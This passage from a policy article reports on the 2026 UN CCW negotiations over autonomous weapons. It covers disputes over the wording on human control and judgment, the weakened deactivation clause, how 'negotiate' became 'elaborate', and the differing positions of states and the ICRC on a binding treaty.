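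The clause on switching the weapon off was weakened more. The United States had objected to "in a timely manner" on the grounds that the law doesn't impose abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed neutralizing or deactivating a weapon, to the extent feasible, once the weapon no longer served its military purpose. That idea comes from the CCW's rules on landmines and deals with weapons left behind after a mission. It wouldn't help an operator stop a wrong attack, though the separate American proposal on suspending and cancelling engagements might. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, the adopted text asks that people be able to stop or neutralize a weapon where feasible.

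The December draft included a limit on the number of attacks, but that limit appears to have been dropped. Norway and Nigeria wanted it back. Norway saw requiring new authorization after a certain number of attacks as a practical way to keep a weapon in line with what its commander intended.

The main standard also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in the final report. Israel supported the new order because the old phrase suggested continuing control over the weapon. Pakistan's delegate objected that "control", without "human" before it, could suggest that a machine might control itself. Belgium's delegate recalled that even the old phrase had been a compromise for states that wanted "meaningful human control".

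Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also didn't want the report to become a step towards a treaty.

Norway, Pakistan, Bulgaria and Denmark all wanted the text to include some human role, but they agreed with Türkiye that it needn't be constant and direct. Sri Lanka was the clearest exception. It argued that real-time control was necessary to avoid gaps in responsibility, though it accepted that armed forces need some flexibility. So states have agreed that people should be able to stop these weapons where feasible, but they haven't agreed that somebody must watch every attack or be able to stop it.

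Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress states had made, but was a good enough basis to start negotiating a treaty.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The decision on a treaty fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state could block the proposal.

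By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what the term meant. Overnight the proposal changed to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

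The conference endorsed the September report and told the expert group to write an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it is supposed to recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument.

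The dispute over the word "elaborate" may matter less than it seems to. In 2019, the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored proposal to set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that treaty in 2024. A bigger obstacle is that states have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, because Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028, as they could in 2026.

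### Why they disagree about a treaty

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would work best, because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029.

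Russia also considers existing law sufficient. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September. The delegate also said that these weapons could make the effects of war less harmful. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. According to Løvold, the head of Russia's delegation reportedly said in November that Moscow had not instructed it to agree to negotiations of any kind.

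Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year and 25 days of meetings in 2027. They thought states should settle the remaining questions in negotiations rather than discuss them again. In September, Austria's delegate had warned that without legal clarity each country would interpret the law in its own way. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

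The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It had warned beforehand that the September report mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, because the experts couldn't agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions. In its August working paper, it had also warned that police forces or criminals might acquire weapons designed to target people, a danger that the law of war doesn't cover. The ICRC wants a treaty with the bans and limits it has already proposed.

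The disagreement over Article 57 supports the case for the treaty. Norway and Finland have both joined Additional Protocol I but disagree about how long a person must be able to act on a new judgment. An engineer can't work out whether to install a radio from a law that allows two such different readings. A protocol could settle this, but only for the states that join it. As of May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined its 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

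Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty without these countries could still influence what other armies buy, but it wouldn't bind several of the states most likely to use such weapons.

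The United States and China may have reached a separate understanding. Voice of America reported in November that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No published text contains this agreement. "Involved" could describe an operator who approves every attack, or a commander who sets a search area and does not supervise the weapon after that.
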